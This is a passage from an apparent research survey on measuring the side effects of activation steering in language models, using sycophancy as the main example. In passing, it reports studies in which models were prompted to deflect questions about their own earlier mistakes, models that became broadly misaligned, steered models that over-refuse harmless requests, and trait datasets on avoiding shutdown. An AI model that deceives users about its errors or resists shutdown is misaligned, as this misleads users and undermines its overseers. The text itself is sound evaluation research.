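An instruction in the prompt can produce the intended behaviour without any editing of activations, and the result can then serve as the reference. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, do this in detail, with sycophancy as one of their examples, though they steer towards it. They let a model write a reply under an instruction to be sycophantic. Then they feed the same reply through the model without the instruction and subtract the activations. The difference, $\Delta_{\text{prompt}}$, is what the instruction did at each token. If $\Delta_{\text{steer}}$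 is what a steering method does to the same activations, the relative error is

$$\frac{\|\Delta_{\text{prompt}} - \Delta_{\text{steer}}\|}{\|\Delta_{\text{prompt}}\|}.$$

Apart from the logarithm, this is the inverse of plain SNR, with the instruction's effect as the wanted signal and no permitted changes. An error of 0 means that steering imitates the instruction's effect perfectly, and an error of 1 means that it does no better than leaving the model unsteered. On Llama-3.2-3B, methods that steer a single layer had errors above 1 at that layer, and their errors fell below 1 only in later layers. One reason is that an instruction acts strongly on some tokens and hardly at all on others, while the usual steering vector pushes every token equally.

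Heyman and Vandeputte also measured how much the activations differ between instructions that mean the same thing. From layer 10 onwards, their best imitation was closer to the prompted activations than the activations for these equivalent instructions were to one another. They used this difference as a point of comparison, but it could also serve as a permitted change for steering, because there is little reason to penalize a steered model for a difference as small as that between two wordings of one instruction.

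The prompted model is far from ideal, however. When Heyman and Vandeputte tested instructions about answer format, four prompted models followed them only 62% to 86% of the time. In their tests of personality traits on Qwen2.5-7B, the best steering method scored 83.9 out of 100 for showing the trait, against 71.6 for prompting at the same level of coherence. A method that beats prompting must differ from the prompted model, so a score for closeness to that model would count some of the improvement as error.

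Steering can produce the intended answer through activations that the unedited model doesn't use, which is another reason not to require a match inside the model. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) found that successful steering did not recreate the model's natural activations for the task in either of the two combinations of model and task it examined. The steering vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Vectors of natural size had little effect, as did copying the natural activation into the steered layer alone. Steering of this kind would score badly against natural activations and well against natural outputs, so a study of side effects has to state which reference it uses.

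### A model trained without the unwanted data

Machine unlearning tries to remove particular training material from a finished model. It has a more principled reference, a model that never saw the material, and the benchmark TOFU provides one. TOFU's makers invented a set of authors, trained one model on questions about all of them, and trained another with some of the authors left out. An unlearning method starts from the first model and should produce a model indistinguishable from the second.

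*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) attempts this by steering. Its method, GUARD-IT, edits the activations only when a question resembles the material to be forgotten. The test compares how probable each model makes wrong answers relative to right ones. It yields a p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models did not really differ, and TOFU counts anything above 0.05 as a pass. When 1% of the authors had to be forgotten, GUARD-IT reached 0.77 on a model with one billion parameters and 0.92 on one with three billion.

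These are strong results, but a p-value doesn't measure distance. When the task was to forget 5% of the authors, the p-values of all methods fell, partly because a test with five times as many questions detects smaller differences. The test can also pass a broken model. One competing method scored 0.58 on the three-billion-parameter model even though an automatic classifier rated its text as largely gibberish. The test measures only the relative probability of right and wrong answers, so the collapse in writing quality was in effect a permitted change.

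Comparing a method with a retrained model can show that the method has removed too much. On MUSE, another benchmark, which uses real news articles, the retrained model still scored 33.1 on questions about the articles to be forgotten, presumably because it could answer some of them from other sources or by guessing. GUARD-IT scored 0.7, which overshoots the retrained model's score by more than 32 points but would be nearly perfect if the target were zero. On the same data, GUARD-IT came within about one point of the retrained model for repeating the articles word for word (19.9 against 20.8) and for general usefulness (55.3 against 55.0).

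Two training runs on the same data don't produce identical models, so a single retrained model is one of many possible references. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) addresses this problem for evaluations that include TOFU's test. Comparing with several retrained models would show how much they differ from each other, and that spread could serve as a tolerance, much like the spread between equivalent prompts.

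When the target is a behaviour rather than a fact, a model trained on filtered data may still behave badly. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained versions of the one-billion-parameter model Olmo on ordinary web text with varying amounts of text from the forum 4chan added. On a standard set of prompts, the model without 4chan data scored 41.4 out of 100 for toxicity, and the model with 10% scored 49.5. Weak steering reduced the score of the model with 10% to 16.3, with little loss in its ability to predict ordinary text. If the model without 4chan data were the reference, the steered model's 25-point improvement over it would count as error.

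This approach also takes a lot of compute, with each of these small models needing up to twelve hours on 16 high-end graphics processors. It may be impossible for sycophancy, which probably comes from a general preference for agreeable answers during training rather than from a set of documents that could be left out. A variant that needs less compute is to train the intended behaviour into a copy of the model and compare the steered model with that copy. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) gives the example of comparing a model fine-tuned for brevity with one steered for it, but lists this comparison as not done.

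### A bad trait added on purpose

Audio researchers know the right answer because they make the mixtures themselves. The closest equivalent in steering is to take a well-behaved model, give it a bad trait, and test whether steering restores the original behaviour.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) does this with dishonesty. In each of its 112 test scenarios, the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) gives the model a role and describes a mistake it made earlier, such as overlooking a security flaw in a code review. The affected user then asks about the mistake. Each system prompt has two versions that differ only in the final instruction, which tells the model either to report truthfully or to deflect. The unsteered truthful version is the reference,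 the unsteered deflecting version is the starting point, and steering has to close the gap between them.

The reference consists of complete replies, so Herbster and colleagues could compare it with the steered replies in several ways. A language-model judge scored honesty and coherence from 0 to 100. On Llama-3.3-70B, the three steering methods raised honesty to about 62–77, with coherence at 87–89. A second measure compared the meaning of steered and reference replies by converting each reply to a vector and taking the cosine of the angle between the vectors. A third measured the probability that the unsteered model assigned to the steered text under the truthful prompt.

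Each of these permits different changes. The comparison of meanings does not penalize rewording, but it may also miss a single false detail in an otherwise similar reply. The probability measure penalizes unusual wording even when the content is right, and it could favour bland or repetitive text, which language models tend to predict easily. A judge of honesty ignores style, so the study needs a separate score for coherence.

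The main weakness of this approach is that the artificial trait may not resemble the natural one. Herbster and colleagues call the malicious prompts a proxy. The instruction to deflect stays in the prompt while they steer, so steering has to overcome an explicit instruction that a model made sycophantic by training would not have. Recovery could be harder or easier than in the natural case.

Fine-tuning can put the trait into the model itself. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studies models that became broadly misaligned after training on narrow bad data, and steers them back. The model from before the bad training can then serve as the reference, though it may also differ from the steered model in other things the training taught. The study uses the strongest steering that leaves no more than 10% of the output incoherent. This limit acts like a list of permitted changes,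 because incoherence up to 10% doesn't affect the choice of strength. Herbster and colleagues similarly accept settings that keep at least 90% of the reference's coherence.

For sycophancy, none of these references is enough on its own. An added trait most directly tests whether steering removes what it should, and harmless inputs show most clearly whether it changes what it should leave alone. The best coefficient can differ between the two, so reporting only one of them means choosing, in effect, which errors matter.

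### Probability that escapes from both answers

A good reference doesn't help if the metric forgives too much. Many steering studies use questions with two possible answers and score only the balance between them. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, for example, takes the logits $z^+$ and $z^-$ of the answer that shows the behaviour and the answer that does not, and computes

$$\frac{e^{z^+}}{e^{z^+}+e^{z^-}} = \frac{P^+}{P^++P^-},$$

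where $P^+$ and $P^-$ are the probabilities of the two answers among all possible next tokens. The division makes the two shares add up to 1, whatever the model does with the rest of its probability. In the following invented example, the model could be a working one or a broken one:

| | Sycophantic answer | Honest answer | Anything else | Two-option score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
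| Steered, weak vector | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Steered, strong vector | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.25 |

Both vectors left a model that almost never gives either answer, but by the two-option score the weak vector had no effect and the strong vector cut sycophancy by more than half. Dividing by $P^++P^-$ rescales each steered model by a different factor, much as the older SDR fits a different filter to each audio output, and the score leaves out whatever the rescaling absorbs. The difference between the two logits, which Luo and colleagues use, has the same fault, as does the difference in log-probability in *Playing Devil's Advocate*.

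It is unclear how often steering causes such a leak, but other changes to a model can cause a large one. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) measured the total probability of the answer letters A and B in models before and after further training. The original model gave the two letters 91% to 95% of its probability. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the total was below 40% in most setups, and it was close to zero in three models that had learned from example answers. These models had trained on answers written as full sentences, so some of the missing probability may have gone to the first words of good replies. A low total is therefore a reason to read what the model writes, but it does not by itself prove damage.

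Raj also let the models write freely. For each prompt, he compared an unsteered reply with replies steered in both directions. In 12 of the 288 sets, at least one reply had not ended after 4,096 tokens, a failure that no two-option question could have detected. He reports these sets but removed them before a judge rated the others, so the average ratings don't reflect them. For two-option questions the remedy is simple, since the model has already computed $P^++P^-$ and a study only needs to report it beside the score.

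## Translating the three kinds of error to a steered model

After choosing a reference and a list of permitted changes, researchers still have to sort the remaining differences. Audio researchers do this by projection, using a recording of each source. There is no such recording of sycophancy, and a reply isn't a sum of a helpful part and a flattering part in the way that an audio mixture is a sum of voices. Researchers can instead sort each behaviour by whether it is wanted and whether the unsteered model showed it. This is a proposal for carrying over the audio categories, not an established method.

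### The two-question test

| | The unsteered model showed it | The unsteered model did not show it |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | Leftover harm, if it is still there | Added side effect |
| Wanted | Capability loss, if there is less of it | Extra benefit |

If a model steered away from sycophancy still flatters its users, that is leftover harm. If it starts to break off mid-sentence, that is an added side effect. If it answers fewer physics questions correctly, it has lost capability. Steering sometimes also produces extra benefits, which have no counterpart in audio because no output can be better than the true source. When Siu and colleagues used one of their methods to reduce hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, some of the model's social behaviours improved too.

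Most behaviours are a matter of degree, so the test needs numbers. Let $b$ be the percentage of prompts on which the unsteered model shows a behaviour, and $a$ the percentage after steering. For an unwanted behaviour,

$$\text{leftover harm} = \min(a,b), \qquad \text{added side effect} = \max(a-b,\,0),$$

and for a wanted one,

$$\text{capability loss} = \max(b-a,\,0).$$

However, percentages can miss cases where steering fixes some answers and makes others sycophantic. Suppose a model is sycophantic on 40 of 100 prompts before steering and on 24 afterwards. The formula counts all 24 as leftover harm. But if only 18 of them were among the original 40, the leftover harm is 18 and steering has added six new cases. A study should therefore compare the two models prompt by prompt. It should also run the unsteered model twice, because models usually pick their words with some randomness, so a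 few answers will change without any steering.

### Cases that are hard to sort

When a steered model refuses a harmless request, two categories seem to fit, because the refusal is new and unwanted and the model has also stopped giving a useful answer. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to decide. It starts from 400 cases in which one of eight open models gave a harmful answer. For each case, a language model wrote 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and ten harmless prompts. Half of the harmless prompts have the structure of the original request, and half have its alarming words. One score is the share of harmful prompts that the steered model refuses, and another is the share of harmless prompts that it does not refuse.

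Canesse and colleagues also tested the steered models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. MMLU scores could stay nearly unchanged while the models refused many of the harmless prompts. The models still had the knowledge, so these refusals are better classed as an added side effect. A workable rule is to count a capability as lost only if the model also fails when asked for it in another form, and never to count the same refusal twice. The score for harmless prompts includes every refusal by the steered model, so researchers also have to run the unsteered model on those prompts to see which refusals are new.

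*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports refusals of this new kind. It used one steering direction for refusals due to missing knowledge and another for refusals due to safety. Adding either direction generally made models refuse control prompts that they otherwise accepted. The effect was large in Llama and smaller in Gemma. A false "I don't know" is especially easy to mistake for capability loss because a knowledge test counts it as a wrong answer.

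It is also difficult to classify an unwanted trait that was already present and grows under steering. If steering against hallucination raises sycophancy from 40% to 55%, the formula gives 40 points of leftover harm and 15 points of added side effect. In audio, if a system returned the wrong voice louder than it was in the mixture, researchers would count all of that voice as interference, because a projection identifies what a sound consists of, not how loud it was at the start. Separating the two amounts is more useful for steering, since turning the steering off would remove only the 15 points. The other 40 are a fault of the model, and it would be unfair to count them against a method that was not aimed at sycophancy.

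This accounting requires a starting score for every trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) plots 53 traits for each of two models, with the unsteered model's expression of the trait on one axis and the average gain from steering towards it on the other. In one model, steering towards hyperbole raised its score by an average of 42, and steering towards hallucination raised its score by 39. Steering towards respectfulness, which the model showed by default, slightly lowered its score. An unwanted trait that starts low and responds strongly to steering is worth watching for as an added side effect.

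People disagree on the answer to the first question when the side effect is a change in political leaning. Siu and colleagues asked models to agree with left-leaning or right-leaning opinions and measured how often they agreed with the left-leaning ones. Steering against hallucination shifted this figure by as much as 28% to the left or 25% to the right, depending on the model. Both shifts are errors if the reference is the unsteered model, but a shift to the right could be an improvement if the reference is an even balance, since models tend to lean left before steering. Unless a study states a political target, it is safest to report the shift with its direction and leave it out of the three categories.

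Shorter answers can belong in any of the categories or none. A user may welcome brevity, but a reply that leaves out a necessary warning is missing something the user needs, and a reply that stops mid-sentence is broken. Length also affects how judges rate other qualities. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, studied how a prompt such as "be friendly" changes styles that the prompt does not mention. For every message they measured the average length of five neutral replies, then asked for about that many words in all later replies. They also dropped "concise", "detailed" and "short" from their list of styles. Controlling length this way is sensible when length is only a nuisance, but in a steering study it could hide damage if the steering itself makes answers too short. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the change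 in length first and then comparing content at equal length.

Some knowledge is both useful and dangerous. One test prompt in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* comes from a user who claims to be doing an authorised security test and asks how attackers try out stolen passwords on a login page. The explanation would help a defender and an attacker equally. As with correlated audio sources, the result depends on which category the overlap is assigned to first. For example, a model might be able to answer 30 questions that are only useful, 20 that are only dangerous and 50 that are both, and steering might remove its answers to the last two groups. Counting harm first shows that all 70 dangerous answers are gone and all 30 purely useful ones remain. Counting capability first shows that 50 of 80 useful answers are gone. Both counts are correct, so a study should report both, even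 though they add up to 120 when only 70 answers changed.

Classifying requests instead of knowledge may help. Canesse and colleagues do this when they put alarming words into harmless questions. But this works only if the request reveals what the user intends, and the security tester's request does not.

Finally, steering often adds a concept, such as a formal tone, instead of removing a harm. There can then be no leftover harm, because the unsteered reply contained nothing to remove. The typical failure is a tone that is too weak or too strong, and the two-question test has no cell for a wanted behaviour that fails to appear. Adding a concept is closer to adjusting an equaliser than to separating voices in a recording. Steering can still add side effects or reduce capability, and the test can sort these errors as before.

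### An invented comparison

The following numbers are made up. Two methods steer the same model away from sycophancy, and researchers measure three percentages. "Broken text" means replies that are unreadable or never finish.

| | Sycophancy | Accuracy | Broken text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | 40% | 70% | 1% |
| Method A | 24% | 69% | 2% |
| Method B | 6% | 58% | 21% |
| Reference | 0% | 70% | 1% |

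The reference is a model with no sycophancy and no other change. Adding up the squared distances from it gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{A}:\quad & 24^2 + 1^2 + 1^2 = 578\\
\text{B}:\quad & 6^2 + 12^2 + 20^2 = 580
\end{aligned}$$

The two methods score almost the same on this measure, but they fail in opposite ways. Method A leaves more than half of the sycophancy in place and changes little else. Method B removes most of the sycophancy but ruins a fifth of the replies. A developer would probably steer harder after the first result and less after the second, but can't tell from the sum which to do.

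The near tie also depends on measuring each error in percentage points. Researchers could instead divide the remaining sycophancy by the original 40 points, the lost accuracy by the original 70, and the newly broken text by the 99 points that were intact before steering. The sums would be 0.36 for A and 0.09 for B, making B look four times better. If they divided each error by the unsteered model's score on the same measure, the 20 additional points of broken text would count as a twentyfold increase, and the sums would be 1.4 for A and 400 for B.

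Siu and colleagues faced this choice in their benchmark. They divide the improvement in the targeted behaviour by the remaining room for improvement, but they keep unintended changes in raw points. Otherwise, they argue, a one-point change on a test with a baseline of 99% would look as large as a 100-point change on a test with a baseline of zero. That is a good reason not to scale side effects by the remaining room for improvement, but it doesn't show that a point of accuracy matters as much as a point of sycophancy.

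### What the transfer assumes

The full audio method, including its ratios and its total, can be applied to a steered model only if a reference exists, the parts can be told apart, and the parts add up. Each of these assumptions can be disputed.

The first premise holds for some behaviours and not for others. Steering has only imperfect substitutes for the true sources used in audio, but the two-question test needs only the unsteered model's score and a decision about which direction is better. That decision is easy for sycophancy and accuracy but may be impossible for political leaning and length.

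Telling the parts apart is harder. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* steered about 50 behaviours in each of three models and had a language-model judge score every reply on 67 behaviours. About 64% of the variation in the cross-effects follows a single pattern, in which replies become either more elaborate or more terse. In replies from the unsteered models, the strongest pattern accounts for only 9% to 10% of the variation, so the shift comes from steering and not from overlapping definitions. Response length explains at most 19% of the cross-effects, so the shift is not merely a matter of word count. A model that becomes terse will probably score lower on both initiative and depth of explanation, and researchers who treat these as separate losses will count much the same change twice.

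Cho and colleagues found similar overlaps with prompts, so editing activations isn't the only cause. When they prompted Llama 3.1 8B to be friendly, the judge rated its reply more professional than the neutral one in only 37.6% of 500 comparisons. They then tried to restore the weakened styles using prompts, steering and two kinds of training. The weakened style often recovered, but this commonly weakened the style they had asked for, apparently because the same choices of words and content affect both.

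Method B has this problem even with only three scores. Suppose that 21% of its replies are also broken on the accuracy test, and that a broken reply counts as wrong. Its 58% correct answers then come from the 79% of replies that are readable, so its accuracy among readable replies is 73%. The unsteered model's is 71% (70 out of 99). Broken text could therefore explain all of B's apparent 12-point loss in accuracy, in which case the sum of squares counts one fault twice.

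Audio researchers measure the overlap between two sources with their inner product, which is the same in either order, but the cross-effects between two behaviours often depend on which one is steered. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* found that among pairs of behaviours that significantly affect each other, 18% to 26% have effects with opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness makes the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. No single number for how much two behaviours overlap can reproduce these opposite effects.

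The third premise, that the parts add up, requires a common unit. In audio that unit is energy, though even there Vincent and colleagues call the total valid only if all the errors matter equally. Steering studies combine percentages of correct answers with judges' ratings, which may only give an order. On a scale from 1 to 4, the step from 1 to 2 may differ in size from the step from 3 to 4, but squaring the differences treats the steps as equal. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* therefore compares rankings.

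A common unit does exist inside the model. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define collateral damage as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w(f)\,\big(f\cdot(x-h)\big)^2\,\big],$$

where $h$ is the activation before steering and $x$ the activation after it, both scaled to length one. The average runs over the directions $f$ of all features other than the target, and $w(f)$ is the importance of each. These terms can be added, because each is a squared movement in the same space. The measure is also a useful warning sign. On Qwen2.5-14B, more collateral damage went with lower accuracy on all six benchmarks that Nguyen and colleagues used, with correlations stronger than −0.9.

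Nguyen and colleagues say the weights can reflect the task or the user's needs. By default, they estimate the weights from ordinary activations, so directions the model uses heavily count for more, even though those directions may not matter more to the user. Squaring discards the sign here too, so a weaker tendency to flatter would count as damage.

The premises therefore justify only part of the audio method. Researchers can sort many behaviours into the three categories and report them side by side without a common unit. But they can't treat the categories as independent, and a total only makes sense alongside the weights they chose for it.

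### An existing split into two parts

The nearest published relative of this scheme is by Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*. They asked language models to rewrite texts, for example to make a text harder to read and slightly longer, and measured four properties with fixed formulas: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each text is thus a point in a space with four dimensions. Let $z_0$ be the original text, $z^*$ the point the user asked for and $\hat z$ the text the model produced. The total error is the distance between $z^*$ and $\hat z$. Chang and colleagues split the error by projecting it onto the requested movement, $z^*-z_0$. The part along that line is miscalibration, meaning too little or too much of what the user wanted. The part perpendicular to it, which they call orthogonality, consists of side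 effects:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{miscalibration} &= \frac{\text{size of the error along the request}}{\|z^*-z_0\|}\\[4pt]
\text{orthogonality} &= \frac{\text{size of the error perpendicular to it}}{\|\hat z-z_0\|}
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose a text has difficulty 0.3 and formality 0.3, and a user asks to raise the difficulty to 0.7 and change nothing else. The model returns a text with difficulty 0.6 and formality 0.5. The increase in difficulty is 0.1 short of the requested 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.25. The unrequested change in formality is 0.2 out of a total movement of 0.36, so orthogonality is 0.55.

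Splitting the total error revealed that calibration improved with model size, while orthogonality hardly did. Median miscalibration fell from 0.67 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 0.46 for the 70-billion-parameter version, but even the best Llama model had a median of 0.72 for orthogonality. Many side effects followed ordinary associations between the properties. When asked for a harder text, Llama 3.3 70B also made it more formal, and its total error was higher when the user wanted the two properties to move in opposite directions (0.54 against 0.40).

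Chang and colleagues tested better prompts, selection of the best of up to 128 attempts, and reinforcement learning, but not activation steering. Their training experiments show why orthogonality and miscalibration should be reported together. When they rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model only for avoiding side effects, mean orthogonality fell from 0.15 to 0.03, but miscalibration rose from 0.99 to 1.46. When they rewarded only good calibration, miscalibration fell to 0.54, but orthogonality rose to 0.37. Before training, the model copied the source text in 13% of cases, which avoids all side effects by doing nothing, like an audio system that returns its input.

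They chose a common unit by convention, rescaling each property so that the middle 95% of their source texts runs from 0 to 1. One unit is therefore about ten school grades of reading difficulty or about 1,400 words of length. They also assumed that the properties are independent when deriving their training method. Both steps are easier to defend for four formulas applied to a text than for behaviours such as sycophancy and honesty. Before scoring, they removed refusals, endless repetition and unrelated text. This affected at most six responses per test in their main results, but the same filter would delete method B's worst failures.

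Their formulas separate the two methods in the invented comparison. Method A has a miscalibration of 0.60 and an orthogonality of 0.09, and method B has 0.15 and 0.57. But orthogonality combines added side effects with capability loss. A method C with 6% sycophancy, 50% accuracy and 13% broken text would get exactly the same two scores as B, although it damages accuracy more and the text less.

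## Harm that remains after steering

Most steering studies report how much the targeted behaviour changed. Leftover harm is the targeted behaviour that remains after steering, and an average change alone doesn't show how much there is. A two-point drop in sycophancy nearly eliminates it if the model started at 2.5, but is a modest improvement if the model started at 8. Even when the starting level is known, an average can't show whether mild sycophancy remains in every reply or severe sycophancy in some.

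### Four ways to count what is left

The shift in the mean is the average score after steering minus the average before. Dividing the drop in the average by the starting average gives the share of the harm removed, and the effectiveness score in *SteeringSafety* follows the same principle. Researchers can also count the prompts on which the steered model still shows the behaviour and those on which steering made it stronger.

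Suppose a judge rates sycophancy from 0 to 10, and the unsteered model scores 8 on each of 100 prompts. A reply counts as sycophantic if it scores 3 or more. One method lowers every score to 4. Another lowers 50 scores to 0 and leaves the other 50 at 8. A third lowers 60 scores to 0 and raises the other 40 to 10.

| | Halves every score | Cures half the prompts | Cures 60, worsens 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
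| Shift in the mean | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Share of harm removed | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Prompts still sycophantic | 100% | 50% | 40% |
| Prompts that moved the wrong way | 0% | 0% | 40% |

The averages don't distinguish the three methods. The count of sycophantic prompts makes the method that worsens 40 replies look best. By the two-question test, each of those replies has 8 points of leftover harm and 2 points of added side effect. The count also depends on the cut-off. If the cut-off were 5, halving every score would leave no sycophantic prompts, and the other two columns would stay the same. It is safer to publish the full distribution of scores, or at least the counts for several cut-offs.

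Audio scores have a similar limitation. An unwanted voice that leaks through at full power for half the recording gets the same SIR as one that leaks through at half power throughout.

A larger coefficient might remove more of the remaining harm if every score has halved, but it might not if the scores for half the prompts haven't changed. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at standard strengths. A coefficient of 8 shifted almost all of them, but often made the text incoherent or off-topic.

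*AntiPaSTO* (2026) steers models towards honesty. It reports the answers that flipped as intended separately from those that flipped the opposite way, so the two can't cancel out.

### Steerability as a slope

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, proposed a measure of how well a steering vector controls a behaviour. On datasets of two-option questions, they averaged the logit difference in favour of the behaviour at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitted a straight line. Its slope is the steerability. With $\bar m(\alpha)$ for the average difference at coefficient $\alpha$, these seven coefficients give

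$$s = \frac{\sum_\alpha \alpha\,\bar m(\alpha)}{\sum_\alpha \alpha^2} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_\alpha \alpha\,\bar m(\alpha).$$

A positive slope means the vector works as intended, and a negative slope means it does the opposite. But the slope doesn't depend on the logit difference before steering, so two models with equal steerability can be left with very different amounts of harm. Suppose two models both have a steerability of 1.2 for sycophancy, and researchers steer both with a coefficient of −1.5. The first starts with a logit difference of 3 and ends at 1.2, so the probability of the sycophantic answer (out of the two) falls from 95% to 77%. The second starts at 1 and ends at −0.8, so the probability falls from 73% to 31%.

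### Prompts that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues also calculated the slope for each prompt separately. They used 40 datasets. Most contained 1,000 questions that a language model wrote to test traits such as willingness to accept correction or preference for short-term rewards. They steered Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, each at one fixed layer.

The slopes varied widely within every dataset. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the prompts. Some datasets split into two clusters, one of which moved in the wrong direction, so the average described neither cluster.

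The question format was part of the cause. Tan and colleagues had balanced the answer labels, so that "A" and "B" stood for the behaviour equally often. Even so, the models were often easier to steer towards one label than the other, and the favoured label differed between datasets. This bias explained much of the variation between prompts in some datasets, but in others most of the variation remained unexplained.

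*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) repeated the count on 36 datasets with Llama 2 7B. Vectors built from each of seven kinds of prompt moved the average in the intended direction, but about a third of the individual samples moved the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. These counts include tiny shifts that would not change the model's answer, so they don't mean that a third of the answers got worse. Both studies used models from 2023 and early 2024, and the percentages may differ for current ones.

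Different prompts and behaviours also need different coefficients. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered replies from three small models, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts. A judge labelled each reply as under-steered (the concept is missing), successful, or over-steered (the reply no longer makes sense as an answer). As the coefficient rose, under-steering became rarer and over-steering more common, so success first rose and then fell.

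Across all coefficients, only 11% to 23% of replies were successful, depending on the model and method. These figures include settings that were plainly too weak or too strong, so they understate the best that steering can do. But for some concepts, replies went from under-steered to over-steered within a narrow range of coefficients, and its location differed between concepts. Fan and colleagues added concepts instead of removing harm. If removal behaves similarly, a single coefficient for all prompts will leave harm in some replies and break others.

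### What predicts steerability

Steerability seems to depend more on the dataset than on the model. Across datasets, Tan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.77 between the steerability of Llama and that of Qwen. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for the relevant property of the data. They tested 38 datasets on six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

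$$\frac{\|v\|^2}{V_+ + V_-},$$

where $v$ is the steering vector, and $V_+$ and $V_-$ are the total variances of the activations for examples with and without the behaviour. The ratio is high when the two groups lie far apart and each is compact. Its correlation with steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82, depending on the model, and 0.76 over all models. It stayed at 0.74 when they controlled for either the layer or the dataset.

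To find out why, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations from overlapping features, so they knew the target's true direction. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the steering vector matched that direction. It correlated only weakly with the number of other active features (−0.33) and not at all with how much the features overlapped. A low ratio may therefore indicate that the vector points in the wrong direction, which a larger coefficient would not fix.

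The evidence from real models is correlational and comes only from multiple-choice questions. A correlation of 0.76 leaves about 40% of the variation in steerability unexplained. The ratio describes a whole dataset, so it can't identify the prompts on which harm will remain.

Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tried to use activations to identify individual steering successes and failures. They steered three models, then ran each model without steering over the reply it had just given. They checked whether the resulting activation was closer, along the steering vector, to training examples with the behaviour or to those without it. In multiple-choice tests, this matched the actual answer almost perfectly for hallucination, acceptance of correction and preference for short-term rewards, with correlations of 0.92 to 1.00, where 0 is chance.

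For sycophancy and avoiding shutdown, it was between −0.07 and 0.30. The training examples for these two behaviours overlapped much more along the vector. In free text, the method was unreliable across behaviours and models, so someone still has to check the replies for leftover sycophancy.

### When the test is multiple choice

Steering can reduce a trait in a model's answers to multiple-choice questions, yet the trait can persist in its ordinary replies. Raj chose his steering coefficients using two-option questions. In his free-text test of four models, steering lowered the average sycophancy rating from 2.29 to 1.35 on a scale from 0 to 4, so 59% of the original rating remained.

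The average score rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 with steering against hallucination. With only 24 prompts per model, that increase could be chance, but there was no sign of a reduction. On the two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the same steering had reduced hallucination in three of the four models. Steering towards hallucination also gave about 2.08 in free text. The average was therefore higher with steering in either direction, but a straight line through the three scores has a slope of zero, which would suggest that the vector had no effect.

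*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) describes a similar gap for personality traits. Steering had little visible effect on open-ended replies, though this finding is based on reading examples rather than scoring them. The situation in the prompt, such as a conversation with an unhappy customer, may have overridden the steering.

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) found that the mean-difference vector was the best method on most datasets, both for multiple-choice questions and for open-ended generation. That supports using multiple-choice questions to rank methods, but a ranking doesn't show how much harm remains after steering with the best one.

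The weak transfer may also come from how researchers build the vectors. Hundia and colleagues built theirs from whole replies instead of answer letters, and in free text they raised sycophancy from about 0.4 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1 in all three models. But they were adding sycophancy, and a vector that adds it well may not remove it equally well.

### When the prompts are unfamiliar

Tan and colleagues tested their vectors under changed prompts, such as ones with an added instruction to show or avoid the trait. Datasets that were easy to steer before the change usually stayed easy to steer (rank correlation 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), but steering was weaker on average. Vectors also transferred somewhat less well when the new prompt changed the unsteered model's behaviour. This is a problem for safety because steering needs to work when an unusual prompt brings out a trait.

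A change of topic can matter more. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about language-technology research and tested them on politics, and vice versa. In the nine cases where a vector clearly worked on its own topic, the median effect on the other topic was 46.5% as large.

The effect of steering varied widely. In Llama 3.1, the research vector lowered the probability of sycophantic answers by 26 percentage points on research questions but by only 7 points on political ones. In Mistral, the same vector lowered it by 4 points on research questions and raised it by 3 on political ones. The political vector in Llama 3.1 lowered it more on research questions (9 points) than on political ones (3 points). Part of the difference may come from how sycophantic the model was on each topic before steering.

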